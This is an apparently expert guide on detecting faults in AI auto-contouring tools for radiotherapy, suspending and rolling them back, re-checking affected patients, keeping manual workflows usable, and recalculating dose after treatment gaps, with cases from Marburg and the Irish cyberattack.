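| Element | Example |
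|---|---|
| Measure | Contours whose Dice coefficient against the approved contour is below that organ's limit |
| Baseline | 1.2%, from 2,000 edited contours drawn by the current version |
| Limit and period | Eight or more in one week |
| Person alerted | The physicist responsible for the tool, or a named deputy |
| Deadline | The same working day |
| First check | Rerun the fixed test set and inspect the week's failures |
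| Authority to suspend the tool | The head of physics or the lead oncologist, either of whom can act alone |
| Condition for closing the alarm | A written cause, or four weeks below the limit with extra checks |

Some errors should trigger action after a single case, such as contours attached to the wrong patient or a spinal cord contour missing from an approved plan. For less serious trends, a department can set a lower warning level that leads to extra checks and a higher one that leads to suspension. The next section covers suspension.

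The rule also has to cover missing data. If the export of contours stops working after an upgrade, the weekly failure count falls to zero and the tool appears to be performing well. The system should therefore report how many contours it compared each week and raise a separate alarm when that number is much lower than usual.

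## Taking a tool out of use and returning to the standard workflow

Once staff have confirmed that an alarm reflects a real fault, they have to decide how much of the tool to stop using. Stopping all of it protects the next patient best, but it also removes contours that may still be good. NICE's experts expected auto-contouring to save 10 to 30 minutes per plan, so without it a department with 12 new cases a day would need two to six more staff hours each day. However, each day the department delays this decision adds 12 patients whose contours and plans someone will have to check again.

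### How much to stop

| Scope | Faults it suits | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| One structure | A repeated error in one organ, such as the humerus contours that changed in Eindhoven after an upgrade | Draw that organ by hand and keep the tool's other contours |
| One patient group | Failures confined to patients whom staff can identify in advance, such as those with hip implants | Send those patients through the standard workflow |
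| The current version | A fault that began with an update and does not appear when the old version runs on the same scans | Reinstall the old version with its old settings |
| The whole tool | Contours attached to the wrong patient, a fault with no known cause, or one that the old version shares | Return every patient to the standard workflow |

Some hospitals already use the two narrowest scopes routinely. Ray, Harms and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practice*, give planning advice from five American centres that use Ethos. They found that its network contoured the kidneys poorly, so they relabelled the kidneys as generic tissue. Ethos then stretches the outlines from the planning scan to fit, and these outlines need much less editing. They also relabel the liver, but only in patients with ascites (fluid in the abdomen).

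When staff withdraw the tool for one organ, they should delete its contour before drawing a new one. The doctors in the Essen experiment left about 70% of the error in place when they edited a faulty draft contour, so a faulty contour left on the screen would probably influence the new one.

Withdrawing the tool for one patient group works only if staff can reliably recognise that group. In the Royal College of Radiologists' hypothetical case of the child with a brain haemorrhage, the department keeps using the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the reporting list. Staff can identify a child by date of birth, but it is much harder to identify a patient with a head rolled by 7 degrees from a scan request. If a fault affects such patients, the department may need to withdraw the tool for a wider group.

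While the cause of a failure is unknown, a department is safer suspending more uses of AI than seems necessary and narrowing the suspension later. A physicist who has seen three bad parotid contours doesn't yet know whether the fault is limited to the parotid model or affects every contour from that morning.

### When the old version is no safer

Restoring the previous version helps only if the new version caused the fault. In the breast-screening case described earlier, the recall rate tripled after an upgrade to the mammography system, although the AI had not changed. An older version of the AI would have received the same altered images. Staff can usually find out by running both versions on some scans from before the fault appeared and some from after:

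- If only the new version fails, and it fails on both sets of scans, the update is the likely cause.
- If both versions fail, but only on recent scans, the scanner, the protocol or the mix of patients has probably changed.
- If both versions fail on both sets, the fault is older than the update and nobody had noticed it.

In the second and third cases, rolling back to the old version would give staff false confidence. In the third case, staff also need to check more patients than the date of the update suggests.

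Going back to the old version may bring back a different error or a security hole that the update fixed. If the contouring model is part of the planning system, the department may have to revert the whole system, and the older software may not open plans made since the upgrade. Reviewers who have spent weeks getting used to the new version's weak points also have to remember the old version's.

### Stopping the tool

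Professional guidance gives little detail on how to carry out a rollback. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), written for radiology departments, advises them to agree a procedure for immediate and significant safety concerns but doesn't set one out. It adds that they should stop using the product until "remedial updates" are available. The College's 2026 guidance mentions temporary suspension as one response to a poor audit result. Langmack and Lane warn that a department could suddenly lose access to a cloud-based tool, but give no steps for going back to manual work.

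Each department therefore has to write its own procedure. No study has compared such procedures, so the case for each step rests on reasoning and the failures described in earlier sections.

Any member of staff should be able to stop a single case. A few named people should be able to suspend the whole tool without approval from management or the supplier, and one of them should be reachable whenever the tool is running. They also need the technical means to suspend it, such as server access, including outside working hours. An unnecessary suspension adds only a few hours of contouring, so it makes sense to let one person stop the tool but require two to restart it.

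In an automated department, the scanner may forward each new scan to the contouring tool, and a script may start planning as soon as the contours arrive. If staff only shut down the contouring server, scans can collect in a queue, and the tool may process them all when someone restarts the server for a test. Staff should disable the forwarding rule and the planning script, then send a test scan to confirm that no contours come back. They should keep the server's logs, because the supplier will need them to find the cause of the failure.

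When a department withdraws a tool, some of its contours will be finished but not yet approved. Staff should quarantine these by moving them to a separate folder or locking them against approval, and should label them, for example "HOLD – version 5.1 – do not plan". A label alone is weak protection. In the Houston experiment, two of the five physicists ignored PTV names that showed whether the margin was standard. The quarantine must also include any margins and draft plans already built from the contours. Deleting everything would be quicker but would destroy the evidence of what the tool produced.

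When a department takes a tool out of use, it should first tell the radiographers on the treatment machines, because they may be about to treat someone. It then has to tell the planners, oncologists, physicists, the person responsible for clinical safety and the supplier. The message should give the version, the organs affected, when the fault probably began and what to do with patients due that day. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests using its AI registry to find other hospitals with the same tool. A small department may have the same fault but too few cases to notice it.

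**Records.** Staff should write down when the tool made its last contour, who stopped it and when, and what they had seen. They should also save the version number and all settings before anyone attempts a repair, because the repair may remove the fault before anyone can find its cause or reproduce it in a test.

### The look-back review

In a look-back review, staff find and re-check patients whose treatment a faulty tool may have affected. They start with a description of the fault that is specific enough to check, such as "the rectum contour ends at least two slices too early". If they look only for "poor contours", two checkers will probably produce different lists.

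Staff should then search back to the date of the update and also check some patients from before it. If the fault was already affecting one patient in ten, a sample of 30 earlier patients would have a 96% chance of including at least one affected patient. Staff should take the list of patients from the tool's log and search by time of contouring. A search by date of plan approval would miss patients who have contours but no plan, and could include patients whose contours came from the old version.

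The checker has to examine the approved contour, because the planner used it. A record that someone edited the contour doesn't show that they corrected the fault. Ideally, someone other than the approver does the check, and outlines the doubtful part before seeing the tool's version.

The next step depends on the type of fault. If an organ's contour is wrong but the beams and the CT scan are unchanged, the planned dose at each point in the body is still right. Staff only need to correct the contour and read off the organ's dose again. If the fault is in a synthetic CT, the tissue densities are wrong, so staff have to recalculate the dose at each point, preferably on a real CT.

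### An example with 120 patients

In this example, the numbers are illustrative. A department uses an AI tool to contour 12 patients a day and installs an update to it on a Tuesday morning. At the end of the tenth working day, a physicist discovers that the new version places every organ contour one slice, or 3 mm, too close to the head. The targets are correct because the oncologists draw them by hand. The log lists 10 × 12 = 120 patients contoured with the new version.

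Suppose staff finish each plan two working days after contouring and start treatment five working days after contouring. Of each day's 12 patients, two have a single treatment to relieve pain, two have five daily fractions and eight have longer courses.

| Group | Patients | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet planned | 24 | New or corrected contours before planning |
| Planned but not started | 36 | Organ doses re-read on corrected contours, and a new plan if a limit is broken |
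| On treatment | 48 | The same, plus a total of the dose so far and a decision before the next fraction |
| Finished | 12 | The true dose to each organ, and extra follow-up if the difference matters |

The most urgent patients are the 48 on treatment and the 12 who start the next morning. If a first check takes 10 minutes per patient, checking all 60 will take 10 staff hours overnight. The department may have to begin with patients who have a steep dose gradient beside the spinal cord or brainstem, and those on short courses, because each fraction is a larger share of their treatment (a fifth of a five-fraction course, compared with a twentieth of a 20-fraction course).

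Because the fault is the same in every patient, a script can correct many of the contours by moving each one back one slice, and then read off the new doses. This is safe only for contours that nobody edited. If an oncologist had already corrected the lower end of a rectum, the script would move that part to the wrong place. Staff can find the edited contours by comparing the tool's original file with the approved version, if the department archived the original.

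For a patient on treatment, the new plan has to allow for the dose already given. Take the man with prostate cancer again, with 60 Gy in 20 fractions, and suppose that no part of his rectum should receive more than 61 Gy. The corrected contour includes a spot that gets 3.1 Gy per fraction, which would add up to 62 Gy. After four fractions the spot has received 12.4 Gy, so the new plan must limit it to

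(61 − 12.4) / 16 = 3.04 Gy per fraction.

If staff had found the fault after 15 fractions, the limit would be (61 − 46.5) / 5 = 2.9 Gy, which is harder to achieve without reducing the dose to the nearby prostate. After 20 fractions, nothing can reduce the dose. The calculation assumes that the same tissue receives the highest dose every day, which is cautious because the rectum moves.

Pausing treatment until the check is complete can be unsafe, because some tumours, such as many head and neck cancers, can regrow during a gap. If the first check shows only a small difference, the oncologist may reasonably continue with the old plan for a day or two while the planner makes a new one.

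The list of 120 may also be too short. If the department uses the same tool in online adaptive treatment, the new version has redrawn the organs at every session since the update. Staff then also have to check patients whose original contours came from the old version, and examine each session separately because each had its own contours and plan.

Patients whose treatment changed, or whose dose differed enough to matter, should hear from their oncologist what happened, what dose they received and what will happen next. The fault has not led to any radiation for the 24 patients who have no plan yet, but they should be told the reason if their treatment starts late. What to tell patients whose dose was slightly different, with no likely effect, is less clear. Telling them is more open and avoids the risk that they learn of it elsewhere. The main argument against telling them is that it may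 worry them without giving them anything to act on. A department should settle this in advance so that the answer doesn't depend on which oncologist a patient has.

Staff also need to correct the recorded dose for the 12 patients who have finished treatment. If one of them needs radiotherapy to the same area years later, the planner will use that record to decide how much more dose the organ can tolerate.

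### Fallback during an adaptive session

Online adaptive radiotherapy needs a fallback for individual sessions, because problems can appear while the patient is on the couch. Staff can treat with the original plan, shift it to match the patient's position or postpone the session. Balaji and colleagues explain that shifting the plan relies on the original contours still being valid. A shift can correct for a prostate that has moved 4 mm without changing shape, but not for a bladder that has doubled in size.

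In Ethos, the scheduled plan is the original plan recalculated on the day's anatomy. The software uses the day's contours to calculate organ doses for both the scheduled plan and the new plan, so if it has drawn the rectum wrongly, the rectal doses for both are wrong. But the scheduled plan's beams don't depend on those contours, so it is the better choice when staff distrust the contours and the anatomy looks similar to the planning scan. Staff still have to compare the dose with the image by eye. If the target lies partly outside the treated area, or a critical organ has moved into it, the patient may have to come back another day.

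Published rates of fallback use range from under 1% to about 8% of sessions, but they measure different things. Groot Koerkamp and colleagues used their back-up plan in 2 of 35 sessions in Utrecht, once because a script failed and once because the planning system shut down. In *First Experience and Prospective Evaluation on Feasibility and Acute Toxicity*, a study of prostate-bed treatment on an MRI-guided machine, staff moved 30 of 554 fractions to a conventional machine because of maintenance or technical problems.

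Postponement seems to be rarer. *Operating procedures, risk management and challenges during implementation*, a hospital's account of its first year of MRI-guided treatment, reports that staff could not deliver 4 of 382 fractions because the new plan failed its quality check.

In other sessions the software works but the doctor prefers the scheduled plan. That happened in about 8% of 105 lung treatments in *Beyond conventional bounds*. In *Moderately Hypofractionated Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Cervical Cancer*, staff selected the adapted plan in all but 3 of 510 fractions. In those three, one patient's bowel preparation was inadequate, one adapted plan covered the target poorly, and one would have given organs too high a dose because the anatomy had changed during the session.

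Shifts are much more common, but many are planned. According to *Facilitating 1.5T MR‐Linac adoption*, staff used a shift without full replanning in 229 of 726 fractions (32%). The prostate-bed hospital deliberately used only shifts at first, to keep the start simple. Later, its staff added a shift to a full replan in eight fractions, three for technical reasons and five because the patient or the anatomy had moved.

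The scheduled plan, which is the fallback, is often noticeably worse than the adapted one. In the cervical cancer study, it gave too little coverage to the PTV around the uterus in 363 of 510 fractions (71%). Only 37% of the scheduled lung plans met the goal for the PTV, although 83% met the goal for the tumour and its breathing movement, without the extra margin. In *Quantifying the dosimetric impact of online daily adaptation for MR-guided RT*, a study of five women with cervical cancer, without adaptation the dose would have differed by more than 2% in 109 of 119 fractions and by more than 5% in 63, mostly because organs would have received too much.

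The Utrecht back-up plans did better. When the team recalculated them on the daily scans, they covered a median of 100% of the CTV, the same as the adapted plans. This is probably because they had the large margins of the hospital's normal non-adaptive treatment. The mean rectal dose was 4.6 Gy higher than with the adapted plans. These results come from only three patients, who were having palliative treatment.

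Ray and colleagues describe how to set up a fallback plan with standard margins in Ethos. The planner first makes a plan for the larger, standard PTV and exports it, then redefines the PTV with the smaller adaptive margin, optimises again and imports the first plan. Ethos creates two versions of the imported plan. One keeps the original machine output and still covers the larger PTV. The doctor approves this version as the scheduled plan. The other targets the smaller PTV, and the team reviews it as a preview of the daily adapted plans. Some hospitals keep a separate non-adaptive plan instead. Ray and colleagues base their advice on experience and have not compared the two methods.

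The larger margin matters most when a department has to withdraw the adaptive tool for weeks. If one session in 17 gives part of the target 10% too little dose, the total dose to that part falls by about 0.6%, compared with 10% if every session does. Patients who started with small margins may therefore need a new standard plan as soon as it becomes clear that the tool will be out of use for more than a few days.

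**Selecting the wrong plan.** Every fallback adds another plan to the list on the treatment screen. The high-risk failures that Balaji and colleagues collected include delivering the old plan instead of the new one, loading the wrong plan after an interruption and confusing plan variants. In Utrecht, staff keep a reference plan, separate from the back-up plan, that the software uses as a starting point for adaptation and that nobody should deliver. The team's software gives the reference plan a table angle of 90 degrees, which triggers a warning, and sets it to a single monitor unit, so the patient gets almost no radiation even if someone selects it and overrides every warning.

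Utrecht also decided in advance on some reasons for switching. Staff go to the back-up workflow if the daily scan is too poor for contouring. They also switch if someone accidentally edits the PTV by hand, because the software can then no longer rebuild the margin. With rules like these, staff don't have to debate the decision while the patient waits.

Ethos gives staff fewer ways to deal with a faulty contouring model during a session. They can edit contours and replace a stretched target with a copy of the original, but they can't replace an organ's contour that way. They also can't change the beams, the goals or the way the software draws a structure. To stop using the network for one organ, they would have to prepare a revised plan before the next session.

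### What must exist before the fault

To be able to restore an old version, a department should keep its installation files, licence, settings, list of organ names and any local scripts, and check that they still run on the current hardware. The Royal College of Radiologists also advises departments to record the versions of equipment that sends data to the tool, such as scanners. Without that record, staff can't tell whether they have restored the conditions in which the old version worked.

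With a cloud-based tool, the supplier may hold the only copy and may replace it for all customers at once. The contract then matters more than the department's own backups. Useful terms include:

- the right to return to the previous version for a stated period after an update
- a named contact for safety problems, with a response time
- the software version, device identifier and error logs for any case under investigation
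- the cost and time limit for converting the department's data when the contract ends
- what happens to the software and data if the supplier stops trading

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends a named contact and terms for data conversion. It also notes that the AI model and the platform that runs it may come from different companies, so the contract should state which one investigates a fault. Otherwise each company could refer the department to the other while the tool stays out of use.

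**Data formats.** The standard workflow must be able to read the tool's output. Most radiotherapy systems exchange scans, contours and plans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. DICOM files contain the shape of a PTV but generally not the rule that produced it, such as "CTV plus 5 mm". After a transfer, the PTV may therefore look correct but not update when someone edits the CTV. The optimiser's goals may not transfer either, which makes the finished plan hard to modify.

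Before buying a tool, a department can test the return to its standard workflow by sending a few complete cases to the older system, recalculating the dose there and editing one contour. If staff planned a patient's treatment from MRI alone, the patient may have no CT scan and would need one before the standard workflow could begin.

### Restarting

Before restarting a tool, the department needs evidence from its own scans that the problem has gone. The Royal College of Radiologists advises stopping until a remedial update is available, but that condition is too simple. An update may not fix the fault, and it can't fix one that came from the scanner.

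The most convincing way to test a correction is to reproduce the original fault first. Staff run the faulty version on affected scans to confirm that the error appears, then run the corrected version on the same scans to confirm that it does not. If they can't reproduce the error, a clean result from the corrected version is weak evidence that the correction worked. They then rerun the fixed test set to check whether the correction caused new errors, and add some of the affected scans to that set.

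Next, the tool can run in shadow mode, in which it processes new patients' scans but clinicians don't see the results. The number of patients needed depends on how common the fault was. If it affected one patient in ten, 29 consecutive patients without it give 95% confidence that the rate is now lower. At 12 cases a day, that takes three working days. If it affected one patient in a hundred, the test would need 299 patients, or five weeks. For rare faults, it is faster to test the tool on old scans with the feature that caused the error.

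A department can reasonably set these conditions for a full restart:

- a written cause, or an automatic check that reliably detects the fault if nobody finds the cause
- a successful test on the affected scans, the fixed test set and new patients in shadow mode
- a completed check of every patient still on treatment
- approval from a physicist and an oncologist
- a message to staff about what has changed and where the tool is still weak

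The department can bring the tool back in stages, starting with organs far from the original fault. Staff should restore the forwarding rules last, after they have cleared the queue of old scans. The monitoring limits may also need new baselines, because the corrected version may need more or less editing than the one it replaces.

### Legal duties

DCB0160 is a clinical safety standard for organisations in England that deploy health IT. It requires a clinical safety report and a hazard log, which is a running list of what could go wrong and how the organisation controls each risk. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists advises departments to use the same process when a problem arises, so the fault, the suspension and the reasons for restarting belong in the log. Suppliers have a matching standard, DCB0129.

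The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, which protect patients, require an employer who suspects a significant accidental or unintended exposure to investigate it. Unless the investigation rules it out, the employer must notify the regulator, which in England is the Care Quality Commission. The employer must also have a procedure for telling the patient, the referrer and the responsible practitioner about a clinically significant exposure. In the example above, these duties could apply to some of the 60 patients who had started treatment, but not to the other 60, who had not.

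The Royal College of Radiologists also asks departments to report adverse incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency through its Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the supplier does. The definition of an adverse incident includes events that "almost caused" an injury, so a dangerous contour that staff caught before treatment can qualify. These reports matter because other hospitals may be using the same version of the tool.

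**European Union.** Contouring software normally counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act, because the medical device rules require an outside body to assess it. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can ignore or reverse an output and stop the system. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital has reason to think the system may endanger health even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. The Act doesn't describe how a hospital should return to its earlier workflow.

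These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. A hospital should check whether that proposal has become law before it builds a procedure around Article 26.

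Other EU rules apply in the meantime. The radiation protection directive (2013/59/Euratom) requires member states to ensure that hospitals record and analyse accidental exposures, report significant ones to the national authority and tell patients about clinically significant ones. Awareness of the device rules seems low. AuntMinnieEurope's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment* reports that only 29% of the hospitals, departments and clinicians that use medical AI consider themselves familiar with the EU's device regulation and its surveillance requirements.

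**United States.** Under the FDA's medical device reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803), a hospital must report a death that a device may have caused or contributed to within 10 working days, to both the FDA and the manufacturer. It reports serious injuries to the manufacturer. Hospitals can report malfunctions that hurt nobody but don't have to. State authorities regulate linear accelerators, and their rules on reporting treatment errors vary.

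A contouring fault can easily fall outside the mandatory federal reporting rules. If a tool leaves the end of a target untreated, the harm may be a recurrence years later, so there may be no injury to report when staff find the fault. A voluntary report is then the main way for the FDA and other hospitals to learn about the fault.

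## Keeping the standard workflow usable

Under a written rollback plan, staff go back to contouring and planning by hand. The plan fails if nobody has time for that work, if the people who used to do it have left or are out of practice, or if the older software no longer runs. All of this can happen gradually while the tool works well. A department that saves 20 minutes per patient may use the time to treat more patients, and new staff may never have outlined a full set of organs on a scan without existing contours.

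### How many hours manual contouring takes

An article from SoR, the British Society of Radiographers, compares six minutes for auto-contouring with three hours by hand for the organs at risk in head and neck cancer. If both numbers are right, ten patients a week without the tool require

10 × (180 − 6) / 60 = 29 extra staff hours,

or about three-quarters of a full-time post.

The original study does not support this sum. *Evaluation of auto-segmentation accuracy of cloud-based artificial intelligence and atlas-based models* (Urago, Okamoto and colleagues, 2021) measured only the six minutes, which was the computer's processing time before anyone corrected the contours. It took the three hours from *Atlas-based automatic segmentation of head and neck organs at risk* (Daisne and Blumhofer, 2013), which had taken the figure from an older paper. Daisne and Blumhofer wrote "up to 180 minutes"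 for complete contouring, including the targets, which oncologists often draw by hand anyway.

Daisne and Blumhofer's own timings were much shorter. In ten unselected patients, one doctor averaged 16.4 minutes drawing the organs by hand and 6.3 minutes correcting automatic contours. But he drew seven organs at most, while a current tool may contour more than 20, and the software was an older type that adapts the contours of a reference patient. By contrast, researchers in Mayo Clinic's *Time savings of 76% using deep learning automation* spent 11.6 hours per case contouring organs to train a model. Few departments could spend that long on a patient's treatment plan.

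| Basis | By hand | With the tool | Extra hours for ten patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quoted comparison | 180 minutes | 6 minutes, with no human review | 29 |
| Daisne and Blumhofer, up to seven organs | 16.4 minutes | 6.3 minutes of corrections | 1.7 |
| Savings that NICE's experts expected | – | 10 to 30 minutes less | 1.7 to 5 |

A department should therefore treat 29 hours as an upper bound and time its own staff. The calculation it needs is

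extra hours = patients × (time by hand − time to review and edit).

If manual contouring takes 90 minutes and reviewing the tool's contours takes 25, contouring ten patients manually takes about 11 extra hours. Only staff who can contour can do this work, so a department with plenty of staff can still have too few people for it.

### Whom to treat first

Most patients who have started treatment can continue while the tool is out of use, because they don't usually need new contours. The exceptions are patients in online adaptive treatment and those whose contours the fault affected. The queue therefore consists mainly of new patients.

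In this illustrative case, a department has lost its contouring tool and can assign 32 staff hours a week to drawing organs by hand.

| New patients in one week | Time per patient | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 who need urgent palliative treatment | 10 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 10 with head and neck cancer | 3 hours | 30 hours |
| 12 with slow-growing prostate cancer | 1 hour | 12 hours |

The work adds up to 43 hours, so some patients have to wait. The Royal College of Radiologists puts patients with fast-growing tumours, including many head and neck cancers, in category 1, the highest priority. If the department takes urgent palliative patients first and category 1 patients next, it uses 31.3 hours and all 12 men with prostate cancer wait. Many of them can safely wait a few weeks, but after a month the queue grows to about 50.

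The department can also reduce the work per patient by leaving out organs far from the beams. If this cuts the time for a head and neck case from three hours to two, staff save ten hours and can contour ten of the 12 prostate patients as well. They have to choose the omitted organs carefully, because the optimiser cannot apply a dose limit to an organ that has not been contoured.

In *Troubleshooting in a Digital World*, Vorwerk, Schmich and colleagues (2025) advise that several specialist doctors set the order of patients together, to make it fairer and more accurate. They also suggest considering travel time, mobility and the need for a hospital bed before sending a patient to another centre.

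### Whether staff lose the skill

The hours above apply only if staff can still contour as well as they used to. The eight radiotherapy centres in De Kerf and colleagues' paper named loss of skill as a major concern, but no study seems to have measured it in radiotherapy staff or trainees. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, which was about colonoscopy.

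Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding polyps at the end of 2021. After that, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date. The team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

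Before the introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after the team adjusted for age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. There is therefore no sign that the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths, though the study was too small to rule it out.

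Three months also seems too short for such experienced doctors to forget how to find a polyp. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the AI's help.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

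| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what chance would produce. However, three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the measure excludes small polyps.

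The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the first days after a rollback would be the riskiest for a radiotherapy department, and manual contours from those days would deserve a second check.

Contouring differs from colonoscopy in ways that could make the loss larger or smaller. An endoscopist with AI still performs the whole examination, but someone who edits AI contours no longer practises drawing them. Departments also use these tools for years, not months. But someone contouring can stop, open an atlas and ask a colleague.

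There is also a reasonable argument that AI helps trainees learn. A trainee who reviews 20 good organ contours a day sees far more examples than one who spends the day contouring two patients, and every example follows the same guideline. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, and in Norway the inexperienced group's improvement with AI did not clearly last.

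Reviewing an AI tool's contours probably teaches trainees what a finished contour looks like better than it teaches them to find an edge on a blurred scan. They can also learn the tool's mistakes, such as always ending the brainstem contour too early. Trainees who draw the organ first, then compare their contour with the tool's and an expert's, get practice in drawing as well as examples to learn from.

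### What real outages have demanded

No published account describes a department that lost only its contouring tool. The nearest evidence comes from larger failures, in which departments lost the computer systems that the standard workflow depends on. Staff need a working planning system to outline organs by hand, and an oncology information system to store appointments, prescriptions and plans and to send each plan to the treatment machine.

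Vorwerk and colleagues describe how this system failed at their university hospital in Marburg, Germany. On 18 June 2024, a software error blocked access to the target contours of two patients. The hospital's IT department fixed it temporarily, but on 24 June the system failed completely and all treatment stopped. Regular backups had stopped after the first error, so the latest usable copy was six days old. The team took 48 hours to realise that restoring it would take at least another week.

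The team set up an emergency server and manually entered the data of the patients on treatment. Fifteen patients went to nearby clinics. Restoration took nine days, and staff then had to manually document the missing data of 229 patients from the days between the backup and the failure.

Making a list of patients was difficult because the daily treatment list was stored in the failed system. Staff reconstructed it from PDF files in the hospital's long-term archive and found the diagnoses in old consultation letters. At first, many staff tried to solve problems independently. The department then put one doctor and one physicist in the planning room full-time to answer questions.

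The 2021 cyberattack on Ireland's public health service affected far more patients. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* (Flavin, O'Toole and colleagues, 2022) reports that the health service shut down its computers on 14 May and all five public radiotherapy centres stopped treatment. The attack interrupted treatment for 513 patients. The centres could not look up who those patients were, how to reach them or how many fractions they had received.

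The health service used the national media to ask patients to call. Staff asked each caller how many fractions they had received, contacted family doctors and searched confidential waste bins for printed notes. Private centres, which the attack had not affected, agreed to treat the most urgent cases. These centres had to scan, contour and plan every transferred patient again, which created a large amount of the work that AI tools normally reduce.

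| Centre | Gap for category 1 patients | Gap for category 2 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin network | 1 to 3 working days | 3 to 6 working days |
| Cork | Median 6 (range 6 to 17) | Median 10 (range 6 to 13) |
| Galway | Median 6 (range 4 to 9) | Median 8 (range 7 to 8) |

All five centres were treating patients again by 30 May, but they were still at half their normal capacity on 8 June. Restoring consistent access to the image archive took four months. After another attack in the same year, radiotherapy in Waikato, New Zealand, stopped for 20 days.

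These outages were much worse than the loss of a contouring tool, so their length is a poor guide to how long a rollback takes. But they show that a department can't count on the standard workflow during a cyberattack, because the same attack can disable the tool, the planning system and the patient records.

### Why gaps matter and how staff recalculate the dose

Some tumours start to regrow faster a few weeks into treatment. If treatment stops for a while, each lost day cancels part of the dose already given. O'Shea, Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Compensation for radiotherapy treatment interruptions due to a cyberattack*, give the usual formula for the biologically effective dose (BED) to the target:

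BED = N × d × (1 + d / (α/β)) − K × (T − T_delay)

Here N is the number of fractions, d is the dose per fraction and T is the length of treatment in days. The ratio α/β describes how strongly a tissue reacts to larger fractions, and planners commonly use 10 Gy for tumours and 3 Gy for late damage to healthy tissue. T_delay is the day fast regrowth begins, and K is the dose lost each day after that. For the fast-growing tumours in their study, O'Shea and colleagues used a T_delay of 28 days and a K of 0.9 Gy per day.

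One of their patients had cancer of the larynx and a prescription of 70 Gy in 35 fractions over 50 days. The attack came after 31 fractions and stretched the schedule to 59 days. With α/β = 10 Gy, the formula gives

planned: 70 × 1.2 − 0.9 × (50 − 28) = 64.2 Gy

with the gap: 70 × 1.2 − 0.9 × (59 − 28) = 56.1 Gy

The loss in biologically effective dose is 8.1 Gy. Biologically effective doses are hard to compare with ordinary prescriptions, so clinicians divide them by 1 + 2 / (α/β) to get the equivalent dose in 2 Gy fractions (EQD2). This gives a loss of 8.1 / 1.2, or about 6.8 Gy, which is more than three normal fractions.

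Extra fractions are an inefficient way to make up the loss. Each one adds 2.4 Gy of BED, but if it also extends treatment by a day, regrowth removes 0.9 Gy of that. Raising each of the last four fractions from 2 Gy to 3.3 Gy would restore the tumour's BED, but healthy tissue that receives the full dose would receive extra dose equivalent to about 9 Gy in 2 Gy fractions.

More options remain when the gap comes early in treatment. Another patient, with cancer of the vocal cord, had received only 6 of 35 fractions. Giving the remaining 29 six days a week instead of five saves about a week, roughly half of the 13 days lost, without raising the daily dose. The Irish centres treated six days a week after the attack, and many patients then needed only one additional 2 Gy fraction. Flavin and colleagues found it harder to compensate for the gap in patients near the end of treatment and had to rely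 on clinical judgement.

The standard method uses a single dose for each organ. If planners use the maximum dose, they overestimate the effect on an organ that mostly receives much less. O'Shea and colleagues therefore wrote EQD2VH, a program that converts the whole dose-volume curve of each organ and target to EQD2. Doctors can compare the original plan with several ways of compensating for the gap and see how each would affect organs such as the spinal cord.

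The team tried the program retrospectively on five patients from the time of the attack. Its results agreed well with those of the commercial planning system for larger structures but not for an optic nerve of 0.5 cm³. The study did not test whether the program leads to better decisions or outcomes. Physics World's *Decision-making tool helps replan radiotherapy after a cyber attack* reports the senior researcher's statement that evaluation of the program was continuing.

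According to Physics World, the program's most important advantage is that it runs without the hospital network. But it needs the dose and contour files from the original plan, which the Irish centres could not open during the attack. A department that wants to use the program in an emergency has to save those files somewhere else beforehand.

### Which preparations are worth the cost

The table ranks five preparations by how directly real outages support them.

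| Preparation | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Daily copy of essential patient data on a separate server | Server, script and regular checks | Staff in Marburg and Ireland had to reconstruct such data by hand |
| Agreement with another centre | Negotiation and test transfers, then new scans and plans if needed | Marburg and Ireland both transferred patients |
| Timed drill | A few staff days a year | Case reports and reasoning |
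| Regular manual cases | Up to three hours per head and neck case | Mixed results from colonoscopy |
| Local copy of a cloud-based tool | Licence, hardware and testing of each version | Reasoning only |

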